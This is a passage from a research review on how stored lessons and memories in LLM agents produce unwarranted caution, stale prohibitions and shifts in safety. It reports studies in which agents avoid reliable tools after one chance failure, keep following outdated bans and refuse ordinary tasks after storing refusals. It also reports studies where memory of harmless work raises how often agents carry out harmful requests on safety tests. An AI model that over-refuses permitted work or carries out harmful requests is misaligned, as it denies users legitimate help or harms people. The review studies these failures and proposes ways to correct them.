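
In half of the settings, the log also included a statement that failures were independent, one-off events. The effect was 4.2 points in those settings and 18.1 points in the others. Only the smaller figure clearly measures mistakes, because if failures can come in clusters, a tool that failed last time may still be faulty and switching could be reasonable. But the prompt described both tools as operational that day, and models that read the irrelevant note almost never switched, so the lesson caused the switching even though it contained no new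 information about the tools.

### Recovery advice that carries over to the next run

Three of the lessons that Nakayashiki prints suggest how a lesson written after one failure can lead the agent that reads it to choose the worse tool. Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that when one backup tool fails, the agent should immediately try the other in the same run. This is good advice, but the next session applied it to a new run and started with the worse tool, explaining that the better one had just failed and that its guidance was to fall back. Mistral Large 4 made the same mistake with a lesson about database errors. Grok 4.7's lesson was more harmful because it called a tool's historical success rate only a "weak tie-break", which encourages a reader to ignore the log. Nakayashiki picked these examples from cases where the reader chose the worse tool, so they don't show how common such lessons are.

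The experiment shows that one unlucky failure, once a model has turned it into a lesson, can make a good tool less likely to be chosen next time. It doesn't show that this happens because the model's estimate of the tool falls, as Denrell's theory assumes. None of these three readers claimed that the better tool was the less reliable one, and the experiment didn't collect estimates of reliability.

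The lesson had this effect only together with the reported failure. When models read the same lesson after a report that the better tool had just succeeded, they chose the worse tool in 0.2% of cases. Perhaps the advice matters only when it seems to fit the latest result, or perhaps reading about the failure twice was enough to make the models avoid the tool. Testing a memory that records the failure as a bare fact would help separate these explanations, and Nakayashiki names this as the next control to run.

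The effect varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after reading their own lessons from the failure. In one of its lessons, Opus wrote that a single failure is normal for a tool that fails about once in eight runs, and advised staying with it. The effect was also below 10 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. The other six models showed a clear effect, the largest being Qwen's at 35 points.

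Searching an agent's memory for tool names would be a poor way to find harmful lessons. Opus named the worse tool in 67% of the lessons it wrote after the failure, yet never chose it. Grok chose the worse tool 10.5% of the time, although none of its lessons named it.

A developer who tests an agent only with planted instructions could also wrongly conclude that it is safe from bad lessons. In another test, the memory contained an unexplained order to use the worse tool first on every run. Kimi K3 never obeyed it in 1,024 answers and Grok obeyed it only four times, but lessons they had written themselves misled both models.

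### Why the mistake may be short-lived

The study tested one lesson read once, so it can't show whether an error would last. But its other scripted runs, in which the agent had used the worse tool, give some idea of what would happen next. After reading a lesson from a run where that tool succeeded by luck, models chose it only 0.4% of the time, about as often as after reading an irrelevant note, and they never chose it after reading a lesson from a run where it failed.

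An agent that switched to the worse tool because of a misleading lesson would be in much the same position after its next run. With a log like this one, it would probably go back to the better tool. This is only a guess, because the agent's memory would then hold both the old lesson and the new one, and no model in the study saw both.

The deployment agent in the earlier example has no such log. Its only record of the direct tool is the run that failed, so nothing in its memory contradicts the warning. Models seem likely to follow a lesson more often when they have no log, though Nakayashiki did not test this.

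In the scripted runs, lessons from an unlucky failure made some models avoid a good tool, but lessons from a lucky success did not make them noticeably more likely to choose a bad one. ReasoningBank's instructions may partly explain this. After a failure, the model has to explain what went wrong and how to prevent it, which encourages a change even when the choice was sound. The difference could also come from the scripts, in which the agent gave a reason for choosing the better tool but none for choosing the worse one.

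### Changing the instructions for writing lessons

Nakayashiki tried two changes to the writing instructions. The first added three sentences asking the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand, and to recommend a different action only if the decision was unsound. The second used the same instruction for successes and failures, and told the model it could say that nothing needed to change. The table shows how often models then chose the worse tool after the better one had failed by chance, excluding the three models that never did.

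| Model | Original instruction | Judge the decision | One instruction for both outcomes | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
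| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 11 | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

Both changes helped on average, but neither made much difference to Mistral, and its printed lesson may show why. Mistral was told to judge the decision, but it wrote that certain database errors are a signal to switch tools at once. This is advice about recovering from an error, and it doesn't imply that the original choice was wrong. Nakayashiki suggests testing whether it helps to have the model state that such advice applies only within the run where the error occurs.

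The request to judge the decision resembles the rule in *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* against writing a failure lesson about an action that was sound. The request was easier to follow here than it would be after trying an unfamiliar tool once, because the record quoted a long log.

Every failure in the experiment was also due to chance. If a tool broke permanently, an instruction that encourages the model to change nothing might keep the agent using it. Nobody has yet tested whether the new instructions make agents miss real faults, so it is too early to recommend them for general use.

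### One failed combination and a ban on the rest

In the text games that Li and colleagues designed, the same actions always lead to the same result, so luck doesn't affect the outcome. An agent can still apply the lesson of one failure too broadly, to cases it hasn't tried.

In the gem game, the agent that banned untried combinations used EvoTest, a method in which a model revises the agent's guiding prompt between games. It played the same game five times and scored 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83 out of a possible 791. It had tried to fuse higher-grade gems only once, when it combined jade and opal and got slag. An early version of the prompt recorded this correctly, but the prompt for the fifth game banned all fusion in the second and third tiers of gems, although the most valuable gems can't be made any other way.

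The written ban can't be why the score stalled, because the score had already reached 83 in the third game. The agent may have avoided fusions since its first failure, and the ban then made this habit a rule. The record ends after the fifth game, so it doesn't show whether the agent would ever have tried another fusion.

Some caution was reasonable, because only six recipes lead beyond the first tier and any other pair of gems is wasted. But the game was the same every time, so a recipe that the agent found once would have helped in every later game. Like the beekeepers' belief that all two-legged bees are dangerous, the ban keeps anyone who follows it from seeing the exceptions.

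Another agent running on Claude Opus 5 used OpenCode, a coding program that lets the model keep files and run calculations. After a failed fusion, it wrote "never combine tier-3 gems", treated its list of recipes as complete, and kept repeating a plan worth 426 points. This agent had found a much better plan than the first agent had, so it might have had less reason to explore. In both runs, the agent wrote a broad rule and tried fewer things after a bad result. But nobody made either agent try a combination that works but that its rule forbade, so it isn't known whether one success would have led it to drop the rule.

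### Raw histories and written lessons

Since a lesson can go beyond the evidence, an agent could store the evidence itself instead. Li and colleagues compared several kinds of memory across 20 games. One kept the complete histories of earlier games in the prompt. Reflexion, ReasoningBank and EvoTest turned those histories into lessons or new instructions. Agent Workflow Memory stored step-by-step procedures from successful games and ignored the failures. They also tested an agent with no memory of earlier games.

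The table gives each method's best score in a series of games, averaged over three series per game. A score of 100 equals a reference score, which for the gem game is the highest possible score.

| Memory | Kimi K3, all games | Opus 5, all games | GPT-5 Mini, all games | Kimi K3, gem game | Opus 5, gem game | GPT-5 Mini, gem game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 53.4 | 48.7 | 20.1 | 24.4 | 28.5 |
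| Raw histories | 63.3 | 60.9 | 48.7 | 28.6 | 17.4 | 32.1 |
| Reflexion | 61.6 | 64.8 | 53.5 | 15.8 | 6.5 | 15.5 |
| ReasoningBank | 59.9 | 60.2 | 51.9 | 11.0 | 17.8 | 18.4 |
| EvoTest | 62.4 | 66.1 | 47.5 | 81.8 | 10.7 | 0.9 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 56.1 | 50.7 | 47.0 | 17.8 | 13.3 | 24.5 |

Across all games, Kimi K3 did best with raw histories, but Opus 5 did better with EvoTest and Reflexion than with raw histories. Written lessons usually did better than no memory, so the gem game's ban is not typical of what lessons do. Agent Workflow Memory, which ignores failures, came last or second to last with every model, so ignoring failures probably isn't a solution, although this method also differs from the others in other ways.

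In the gem game, by contrast, Reflexion, ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory all reached lower best scores than an agent with no memory, whichever model they used. Stored lessons would explain this if they discouraged agents from looking for new recipes, because an agent that starts afresh each time gets several independent chances to find a good one. With Kimi K3 and Opus 5, ReasoningBank raised the average score but lowered the best one, possibly because the agents settled for a safe but modest plan.

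The evidence is weak, though. Each figure for the gem game rests on three series, and their results varied so much that luck could explain most of the differences between the figures. EvoTest produced the ban for Opus 5, but in the same game it gave Kimi K3 by far its best result. Li and colleagues warn that the ban doesn't establish why raw histories and written lessons led to different scores overall. They suggest linking each rule to the records behind it, so that an agent can check how much evidence supports it. In the gem game, such a link would have shown that the ban on two tiers rested on a single failed pair.

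### Human players after a setback

Li and colleagues also recruited students to play the games, and compared how people and agents behaved after their scores dropped. They looked at the three best players in each of the ten games that stayed the same between rounds, and at Opus 5 with all six kinds of memory. People set a new personal record in the round after a drop in 13 of 39 cases (33%), compared with 52 of 238 (22%) for the agents. People also varied their actions more between consecutive rounds, with a similarity score of 0.54, compared with 0.66 for agents, where 1 means identical sequences of actions.

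This might mean that good human players respond to failure by trying something new. But Li and colleagues selected these people for their high best scores and didn't select the agents' runs that way, so one would expect the people to set more records. The gap could also be chance, since there were only 39 human setbacks. And the agents' figures include agents with no memory, so they can't show that written lessons were responsible. Li and colleagues caution in their appendix that these comparisons are descriptive and don't test causes, although in their discussion they attribute the best players' higher scores to trying more varied strategies.

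People sometimes stopped exploring too. In a game about predicting the outputs of an unfamiliar machine, one of the two best players tried 40 test inputs in the first round, 17 in each of the next two, one in the fourth and none in the fifth.

### When rewriting spoils good lessons

A lesson can go wrong even when the agent never had a bad result. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, studied systems in which a model keeps rewriting its stored lessons as new experience comes in. Their clearest test used 19 puzzles about coloured grids, all of which GPT-5.4 had solved without a memory. They gave it the correct solutions one at a time and had it update its lessons after each. After ten rounds, its accuracy on the same puzzles had fallen from 100% to 52.6%. (The paper's abstract puts the failures at 54%, but its main text and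 charts indicate about 46–47%.)

When the model instead wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, accuracy stayed at 100%. The solutions were the same, so the damage must have come from the repeated updates. The test included no failure to overreact to and no option to avoid, so it is evidence about memory errors in general, not about caution.

A larger test comes a little closer to showing avoidance. Without a memory, GPT-5.4 solved each of 33 puzzles at least once in ten attempts. After ten passes of updating its lessons, it failed 13 of them on all ten attempts. The lessons may have led the model to avoid approaches that had sometimes worked, but they may just as well have confused it, and it's impossible to tell which from the scores.

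Zhang and colleagues then restricted what the model could do with its lessons, to find out which part of the process causes the harm. The table shows the model's accuracy after 400 steps.

| What happens after each puzzle | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model rewrites its stored lessons | 43.2% |
| It adds lessons and can see the old ones | 50.0% |
| It adds or deletes lessons but can't edit them | 64.0% |
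| It adds lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| The system keeps only the raw records | 76.6% |

Hiding the old lessons from the model while it wrote new ones raised accuracy from 50% to 70%. This matters when an agent finally gets a good result with a tool it has been avoiding, because a model that reads the old warning while writing about that result may describe it as an exception. ReasoningBank adds lessons without rewriting old ones, which avoids damage from rewriting but also keeps the old warning.

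Giving a stronger agent full control of the memory did not solve the problem. Four models that could inspect, revise and delete their own memories each improved at first and then declined. After 400 steps, GPT-5.5 scored 68%, compared with 78% without a memory, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 18%, compared with 28%. GLM 5.2 was back at 22%, its score without a memory. Only Claude Sonnet 5 still did better with a memory than without one, at 48% compared with 40%, but it had reached 58% earlier.

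Zhang and colleagues also describe how a model can drop a lesson's conditions as it rewrites the lesson, so that advice about one type of task seems to apply to all of them. In a series of 15 science tasks, a memory kept across tasks collected lessons that a language model classified as overgeneral at about five times the rate of a memory that was reset for each task. A warning could lose its conditions in the same way, so that "direct deployment failed during a network fault" becomes "direct deployment is unreliable".

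In one online shopping test, removing a single stored procedure raised the agent's success rate. The procedure had led it to keep clicking to the next page when it should have bought something. This looks a little like caution, but the procedure may not have come from a bad purchase. The same method would suit the deployment agent, because deleting only the warning and rerunning the same tasks would show how much the warning affects the agent's choices.

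### What a raw record can and can't correct

Zhang and colleagues found that raw records of past runs were often at least as useful as lessons. On simulated household tasks, GPT-5.4 mini succeeded 54% of the time with no memory, 90% with complete records, and between 58% and 85% with four versions of lesson-based memory. In a second environment, where agents operate apps, lessons worked better for two of the four models tested.

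But storing raw records next to a misleading lesson may not be enough to undo its effect. The models in Nakayashiki's experiment could see hundreds of past results for each tool, and some still followed a lesson based on a single result.

The form of a summary also matters. In the button game that Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues gave to GPT-4, a table of tries and average payoffs worked better than a raw list of results. Unlike a lesson, such a table doesn't recommend anything. An entry like "Direct deployment: 1 try, 0 successes" is shorter than a full record and still shows how little the agent knows, which a written warning usually leaves out. A count also can't mislead a reader about combinations the agent never tried.

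### Testing a lesson before storing it

Another approach is to check whether a lesson helps before the agent relies on it. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) first measured the effects of unchecked lessons, which agents wrote in free form after each task. Many of these lessons helped on similar tasks but did harm on tasks that only looked similar. Broad lessons with no clear conditions did the most harm, but some became useful once the researchers narrowed the conditions for using them.

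Their system therefore treats every new lesson as a hypothesis. The model has to state when the lesson applies, what the agent should do differently, what should improve, and how to check the result. The system then runs the agent with and without the lesson on three kinds of test:

- Eight tasks where the lesson ought to help. The average score must rise by at least 3 percentage points.
- Sixteen tasks chosen to expose a lesson that is too broad. It may fail on at most 5% of them.
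- Sixteen tasks that the agent could already do. The average loss must not exceed 1 percentage point.

The second limit is strict, since one failure in 16 is already 6.25%. If a lesson helps but fails in a recognisable group of cases, the system narrows the lesson's conditions once and tests it again. Otherwise it discards the lesson.

In one run, the system stored only 104 of 380 proposed lessons. Another 101 passed the first test and seemed to be improvements, but failed an average of 23% of the tasks designed to expose their flaws. When Tang and colleagues removed that second group of tasks, the share of stored lessons that were harmful rose from 3.6% to 10.6%. Replacing the tests with a language model's judgment lowered the agent's success rate on web tasks from 39.8% to 36.7%.

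These figures cover all kinds of harmful lessons, and Tang and colleagues don't report separately on warnings that made an agent avoid something good. Their results therefore don't show how well the system prevents unwarranted caution. In principle it is well suited to preventing it, because a run without the warning lets the agent try the avoided tool again.

Suppose the system tests the warning "avoid direct deployment" by running eight practice deployments, each once with the warning and once without. Without it, the agent uses the direct tool, which works 95% of the time. With it, the agent uploads by hand, which works 90% of the time. The warning passes only if manual upload succeeds more often than direct deployment across the eight pairs. If the runs are independent, the system would reject this bad warning at the first test about five times out of six, even though it was based on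 a real failure, and would pass it by luck the rest of the time.

Testing lessons this way requires many extra runs. The three groups contain 40 tasks, so testing one lesson takes about 80 runs if the system does each task once with the lesson and once without it. The agent may propose up to three lessons after every task. Testing also requires a reliable way to score the results and a place to practise where failures do no harm, which may not exist for payments or changes to a live database.

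A lesson that fails on 17% of such tasks would still succeed on 16 out of 16 about one time in 20. Tang and colleagues therefore keep monitoring lessons after storing them, and stop retrieving any that lead to too many violations. This monitoring should catch bad recommendations, because the agent acts on them and fails. It will probably catch fewer bad warnings, because when the agent succeeds with a substitute, the warning seems correct.

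## A stored prohibition that outlasts its reason

A warning can be right when an agent stores it and wrong a few weeks later. Often somebody has already written down the correction, and the agent only has to read it. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested whether agents read such corrections.

### A ban on discounts

In the main scenario, the agent works for a fictional software company and inherits six one-line memories from earlier agents and analysts. Each has a date and a link to an archived source record. According to one memory, a discount brought in 31% more new accounts and 18% more revenue but cut renewals by 12 points. That memory ends with advice not to use the discount again. The other five are favourable to measures such as shorter onboarding or referral bonuses.

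On day 76, the agent learns that a competitor is undercutting the company and that fewer new customers are completing onboarding. It names a provisional plan and may request the source records of up to two memories. Three days later, it receives any records it requested, learns that the competitor has cut prices again, and must choose one of five actions.

In half of the episodes, the ban on discounts still holds. In the other half it is stale, because a re-analysis on day 68 found that the drop in renewals was an error, and the ban was withdrawn and the discount approved as a response to price competition. Nobody updated the memory, but an agent that requests the memory's source also receives the re-analysis.

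Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI checked the source of the ban in 20.1% of 900 episodes. An agent that picked two memories at random would have checked it in 33.3%. Nakayashiki then replaced the bad result and the ban with neutral remarks, leaving the praise for the discount in place, and the figure rose to 66.9%. Because both were replaced at once, the experiment doesn't show which one made agents less likely to check.

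Agents may check what they intend to rely on. In earlier work by Nakayashiki, agents mostly checked memories that supported their current plan. Here, no agent in the episodes with the outdated ban planned on day 76 to offer the discount.

When the ban was outdated and agents chose both checks themselves, they followed it in 116 of 150 decisions (77.3%). They chose the discount in all 32 episodes where they had requested the ban's source, but in only 2 of the other 118.

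The timing probably made the task harder than necessary. The agents had to use both checks before they heard about the second price cut, which made the discount tempting. An agent with a check left on day 79 might have used it to revisit the ban.

### One check in the right place

In another group of episodes, Nakayashiki used one of the two checks to show the agent the source of the ban, whatever the agent had asked for. Correct decisions, meaning choices approved in the current record, rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. Later runs gave similar results.

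| Test with an outdated ban | Correct decisions, agent chooses both checks | Correct decisions, one check forced |
|---|---|---|
| Discount, first run | 34 of 150 | 145 of 150 |
| Discount, new wording | 38 of 150 | 147 of 150 |
| Supplier, original text | 38 of 150 | 130 of 150 |
| Supplier, corrected text | 36 of 150 | 146 of 150 |
| Discount, conditions in mixed order | 24 of 150 | 145 of 150 |
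| Discount, ten other models | 92 of 250 | 247 of 250 |

In the supplier runs, a purchasing agent inherits a ban on depending on a cheap supplier that had missed its delivery targets. The ban was right at first, but the supplier then improved. The original text included a three-day deadline that made changing suppliers look impractical, even to agents that had read the new record. So Nakayashiki corrected the sentence about the deadline and repeated the test.

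Models that rarely checked the source of the ban on their own gained the most from being forced to check it. In the first run, Claude Opus 5 never checked unprompted, and the forced check raised its share of correct decisions by 88 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5 usually checked unprompted and gained only 16 points.

Two controls count against the possibility that any extra record makes agents bolder, whatever it contains. When the ban still held, forcing the check barely changed decisions: 150 of 150 respected the ban, compared with 149 without the forced check. When Nakayashiki forced a check of some other memory, without replacing any request for the ban's source, correct decisions rose only from 24 to 35 of 150, which could be chance.

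Removing prohibitions from an agent's memory would create the opposite problem, too little caution. When the memory contained no ban but the archived ban was still in force, agents that chose their own checks offered the discount in 32 of 150 episodes. Agents forced to read the source never offered it, so the check corrected both this problem and excessive caution.

The forced check shows how many bad decisions came from checking the wrong records, but no one could use it as a policy because it depends on Nakayashiki knowing which memory was outdated. A developer who knew that could just correct the memory. Some systems try to automate the correction. *PACMI* (2026) describes one that records which memories depend on one another and updates their status when new evidence arrives, so the agent doesn't have to guess what to check.

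### Helping agents choose what to check

Nakayashiki also tried a remedy that doesn't require knowing which memory is wrong. In one added sentence, Nakayashiki told agents to prefer memories that state a limit or prohibition on an action they were considering. Three of the six memories in this test contained a restriction, and only the one on discounts was outdated.

With two checks, agents given the rule looked at the source of the outdated ban in 99.7% of episodes, compared with 10% for agents without the rule. Correct decisions rose from 16 to 150 out of 150. A rule to prefer the oldest memories had no effect, so the gain came from the content of the first rule, not merely from having a rule.

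With only one check, the new rule raised the figure from 0.3% to 43.7%. An agent choosing at random among the three restrictions would reach 33%, and two of the six models did worse than that. So the rule gets agents to check restrictions but doesn't reliably lead them to the outdated one. It helped that the outdated restriction concerned the most tempting action. An agent following this rule could spend its checks on restrictions that still hold and miss an outdated one.

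In another test, Nakayashiki showed agents the date of the latest source record next to every memory. Three of the six memories had a newer record, including the one about discounts. Agents checked the outdated ban in 15.3% of episodes with the dates and 19.3% without them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A newer date shows that the archive has a newer record, but not whether that record matters. Agents also read in the prompt that the archive would return "the original experiment record", so they may not have expected anything newer.

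Combining the two ideas worked much better. When agents could see the dates and the rule also mentioned newer records, they used their only check on the outdated ban in 98.7% of episodes. But the ban was the only memory in this test that fitted the rule's description, so the result mainly shows that the models can follow such an instruction.

Without any rule, agents were also more likely to find the correction if they could make more checks.

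| Checks allowed | Agents that checked the ban's source | Expected from random choice | Gain in correct decisions from a forced check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 16.7% | not tested |
| 2 | 17.0% | 33.3% | 76.7 points |
| 3 | 41.7% | 50.0% | 54.0 points |
| 4 | 88.7% | 66.7% | 10.7 points |

With four checks, agents looked at the ban more often than chance would predict. They look at two or three other memories first, but they don't seem to be avoiding the ban. Allowing more checks only partly solves the problem for an agent with hundreds of stored lessons, because it can't check two thirds of them before every decision.

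The effect of an instruction about what to check also depends on its wording. In a follow-up, *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (Nakayashiki, 2026), the memory contained praise for the discount but no mention of the ban, which appeared only in the memory's source. Opus 5 went to the right source in 40 of 40 episodes when told to check a record that could rule out an option it wasn't planning to take. It did so in only 7 of 40 when that instruction was slightly reworded, and in none when simply given the memory's reference number.

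Nakayashiki continued the test until the models made a decision. When the source's ban was no longer in force, the original wording raised Opus 5's share of correct decisions by 100 percentage points but lowered Claude Fable 5.1's by 32. A developer would therefore need to test such a rule on the model that will use it.

### Reading a record instead of risking another failure

As in the hot stove effect, agents in the discount scenario stayed mistaken because they didn't get the information that would have corrected them, and they changed course once they had it. But Nakayashiki wrote the bad result into their memory, so the experiment doesn't show that a bad result lowers an agent's own estimate. It also covers only one decision per agent, so it doesn't show how long the mistake would last.

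An agent can read a record to find out whether a stored prohibition is outdated, without risking another bad result. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a ban on discounts is outdated. If it is, the discount would earn €10,000 more than the current plan, and if it isn't, the discount would lose €5,000. Counting only this decision, trying the discount would lose €4,250 on average. Checking the source costs €100 of an analyst's time and settles the question, so the agent would offer the discount only if the ban was outdated. That is worth €500 on average, or €400 after paying for the check.

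This works only if someone else has already gathered the evidence, as the company in the scenario did when it kept tracking the customers who got the discount. In the earlier example, the source of the warning about the direct deployment tool is the record of one failed run, so reading it would not show how well the tool usually works.

If checks take a lot of time or resources, the agent must also choose which ones to make. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the principle that a check is useful only if its result could change what the agent does. For instance, an agent may ship routine documents to a stored address without confirming it, but should confirm the same address before shipping something valuable.

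In the simplest version of their model, p is the probability that the memory is wrong, θ is the loss from acting on a wrong memory, κ is the cost of not acting, and c is the cost of a check that always gives the right answer. If pθ is less than κ, an agent that can't check should act, and a check is worthwhile when

c < p(θ − κ)

because it may prevent a costly mistake. If pθ is greater than κ, an agent that can't check should decline, and a check is worthwhile when

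c < (1 − p)κ

because it may show that there was no need to decline. On simulated tasks, a system that Wang and colleagues built on this principle spent 33.9% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information. Neither approved any harmful actions by their main measure.

However, this system checks only the memories behind an action the agent has proposed, and a stored prohibition may keep the agent from proposing the action. In the discount scenario, the system might check the evidence for shorter onboarding and never check the ban on discounts. To catch unwarranted caution, it would have to start from the actions the agent has ruled out.

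### Outdated instructions in software projects

Nakayashiki doesn't estimate how often stored prohibitions go out of date in real use. The scenarios are artificial, with only six memories each, and the correct decision is defined as the one the current record approves. No simulated customers responded to the discount, so the experiment can't confirm that avoiding it was the worse choice. It also doesn't show that agents generally use their checks badly, since checking the evidence for the current plan may be more useful if prohibitions rarely go out of date. Nakayashiki ran all the replications and the experiment on lessons from chance failures, so independent evidence is especially valuable.

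Developers write instruction files to tell programming agents how a project works, and agents read them at the start of every session. According to *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), these files keep growing because people rarely delete old instructions. Treude and Baltes checked 356 projects and found possibly outdated references to code in the instruction files of 23% of them.

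That figure doesn't show how many prohibitions are outdated, but there are real cases. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes one at the software company Supabase. For 13 days after the company's dashboard moved to version 19 of React, a toolkit for building web pages, a file still contained an instruction for agents to avoid React 19 patterns.

Xu and Wu also built 40 small projects in which the instruction file asked for one coding convention and the existing code used another. Agents followed the file in 90.1% of choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs and still usually followed the file. Seeing contrary evidence was not enough to make agents drop the rule in these projects, although it nearly always was in the discount scenario. This is probably because the archived record in that scenario explicitly withdrew the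 ban, whereas code that differs from a rule may simply be breaking it. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) likewise found that models struggle to recognise when a change in one part of a user's situation makes related memories invalid.

Adding one sentence that gave existing code priority over documentation raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. But the documentation was the outdated source in every project. If a team had just introduced a prohibition and not yet changed its code to match, the same sentence could lead an agent to ignore the prohibition.

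Agents can also stop following a prohibition while it is still valid. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, found that Mistral Large 3's compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 of a session to 33% at turn 16. Over the same turns, the model always included a required reference number. These were formatting rules, so agents may follow bans on dangerous actions more consistently.

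An outdated instruction to do something is easier to notice than an outdated ban, because following the instruction often causes an error and obeying the ban does not. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied a project whose instruction file still gave the old location of some tests. Agents tried the old location in 78 of 80 runs, and generally found a way around the problem within a few steps. They never corrected the instruction file even after this, so the next session would start with the same mistake.

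## Agents that store their own refusals

The agent in the discount scenario inherited a prohibition, but an agent can also create its own by storing a record each time it declines a request. Suppose the agent in the customer-list example, which wrongly turned away an account manager, stores that refusal too. When the next account manager makes a request, the agent may then retrieve two refusals instead of one.

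But a working agent mostly stores completed tasks, which may make it less cautious. Zhao and colleagues tested both stored refusals and stored completed tasks. They measured caution by the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful test requests that an agent carries out.

### Harmless work makes agents less cautious

In the first experiment, agents used Agent Workflow Memory, which had stored step-by-step procedures from 812 harmless tasks on test websites such as shops and forums. Zhao and colleagues then froze the memory and gave the agents 100 harmful requests from BrowserART, a safety test for agents that use a web browser. They did the same in a simulated home, with 269 harmless tasks for learning and 269 dangerous ones for testing. The table shows the attack success rates.

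| Model | Browser, no memory | Browser, with memory | Home, no memory | Home, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 50% | 21.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 23% | 30.1% | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 61% | 24.5% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 53% | 25.3% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62% | 76% | 20.1% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62% | 73% | 20.4% | 29.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 77% | 15.6% | 21.2% |

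Claude's increase in the browser test was only six requests, which could be due to chance. But the rate rose for all seven models in both settings, and again in a third test, so chance can't explain the overall pattern.

The stored experience contained nothing dangerous. One household agent had learned to find and activate "key components such as lighting". When told to turn on a candle and put it in a cabinet, the agent cited this lesson and planned to follow the instruction.

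In a second experiment, agents used ReasoningBank, which keeps adding lessons during use, and GPT-4o's attack success rate in the browser test rose from 37% to 51%. Longer prompts did not cause the increase. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the lessons with system prompt padding of the same average length, the rate was 38%. For Claude, the rate was 17% without lessons, 22% with them and 17% with the padding. The padding mostly restated the instructions, though, and didn't look like a memory. Irrelevant lessons would have been a stricter control, because any text presented as past experience might encourage an agent to act.

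Retrieving more lessons at once made the agents carry out more harmful requests. When Qwen3-32B kept learning from harmless tasks for more than 800 steps, the attack success rate on a third safety test rose from about 52% to over 55% and never returned to its starting level.

Some of the increase reflects greater skill rather than less caution. Three annotators examined cases in which the lessons had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In the browser test, they attributed 95% of GPT-4o's cases to lessons that encouraged it to act. But in the simulated home, they attributed 26.5% of GPT-4o's cases and 38.9% of Claude's to lessons that mainly corrected the format of the agent's answer. Without those lessons, the agent had failed at the task because its answer was badly formatted, so it had been safe partly by accident.

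### Adding refusals to the memory

Agents in real use also receive harmful requests, and they may refuse some and carry out others. To imitate this, Zhao and colleagues added 50 harmful tasks to the harmless ones from which ReasoningBank agents learned. They controlled by hand whether each agent stored only refusals, only completed tasks, or a mixture of both from the harmful tasks. They then tested all the agents on other harmful tasks and on harmless ones.

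The results appear as curves, without exact values. Agents that stored completed harmful tasks became steadily more likely to carry out new ones. Storing refusals kept the attack success rate down, but the agents then succeeded at fewer harmless tasks. In the simulated home, agents that stored a mixture of both carried out fewer harmful tasks than those that stored only completed ones, and succeeded at more harmless tasks than those that stored only refusals. The pattern was similar for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Qwen models.

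Zhao and colleagues interpret the lower success on harmless tasks as over-refusal. But they counted successes, not refusals, and an agent can fail a task without refusing it. Their agents retrieved three stored items at each step. If one was a refusal, it may have displaced useful advice, and the agent may have tried the task and failed. Counting how many of the failed harmless tasks ended in a refusal would show which explanation is right.

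Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) give a more direct count in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*. They filled the start of a conversation with harmful requests, each followed by a short refusal, and then gave the model an ordinary task such as checking a bank balance. The table shows how often each model refused the ordinary task.

| Model | No earlier refusals | After 5 refusals | After 20 refusals |
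|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 9.2% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.6% | 9.2% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0% | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 4 (4B) | 15.7% | 20.4% | 20.8% |
| Gemma 4 (26B) | 0.8% | 1.5% | 1.8% |

Correct refusals of harmful requests can lead a model to refuse harmless ones, though the effect ranges from large to negligible. Researchers measured this with refusals they wrote themselves and placed directly in the conversation. An agent with a memory would retrieve a refusal only when it seemed relevant, which could make the effect weaker in general but stronger for requests that resemble a refused one.

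Refusals didn't reliably make the models safer either. On AgentHarm, a set of openly harmful tasks, 20 earlier refusals reduced the share of tasks that Qwen3-30B handled safely from 63% to 22%. Sun and colleagues suggest that the pattern of refusals confused the model.

### Whether this is the hot stove effect

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes two ways that stored lessons go wrong. The first is self-reinforcing error. *Honest Lying* (2026) gives the example of an agent that wrongly concludes that an approach always fails and so never tests it again, which is the hot stove effect. The second is over-generalisation, in which an agent blindly applies a lesson from one situation to another.

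Zhao and colleagues' results fit over-generalisation better. The stored refusals concerned harmful tasks, and the researchers decided which ones the agents kept. None came from refusing a harmless request, from a bad outcome after accepting one, or from bad luck. The agents did worse on harmless tasks presumably because they retrieved these refusals for them, or drew too general a rule from the refusals.

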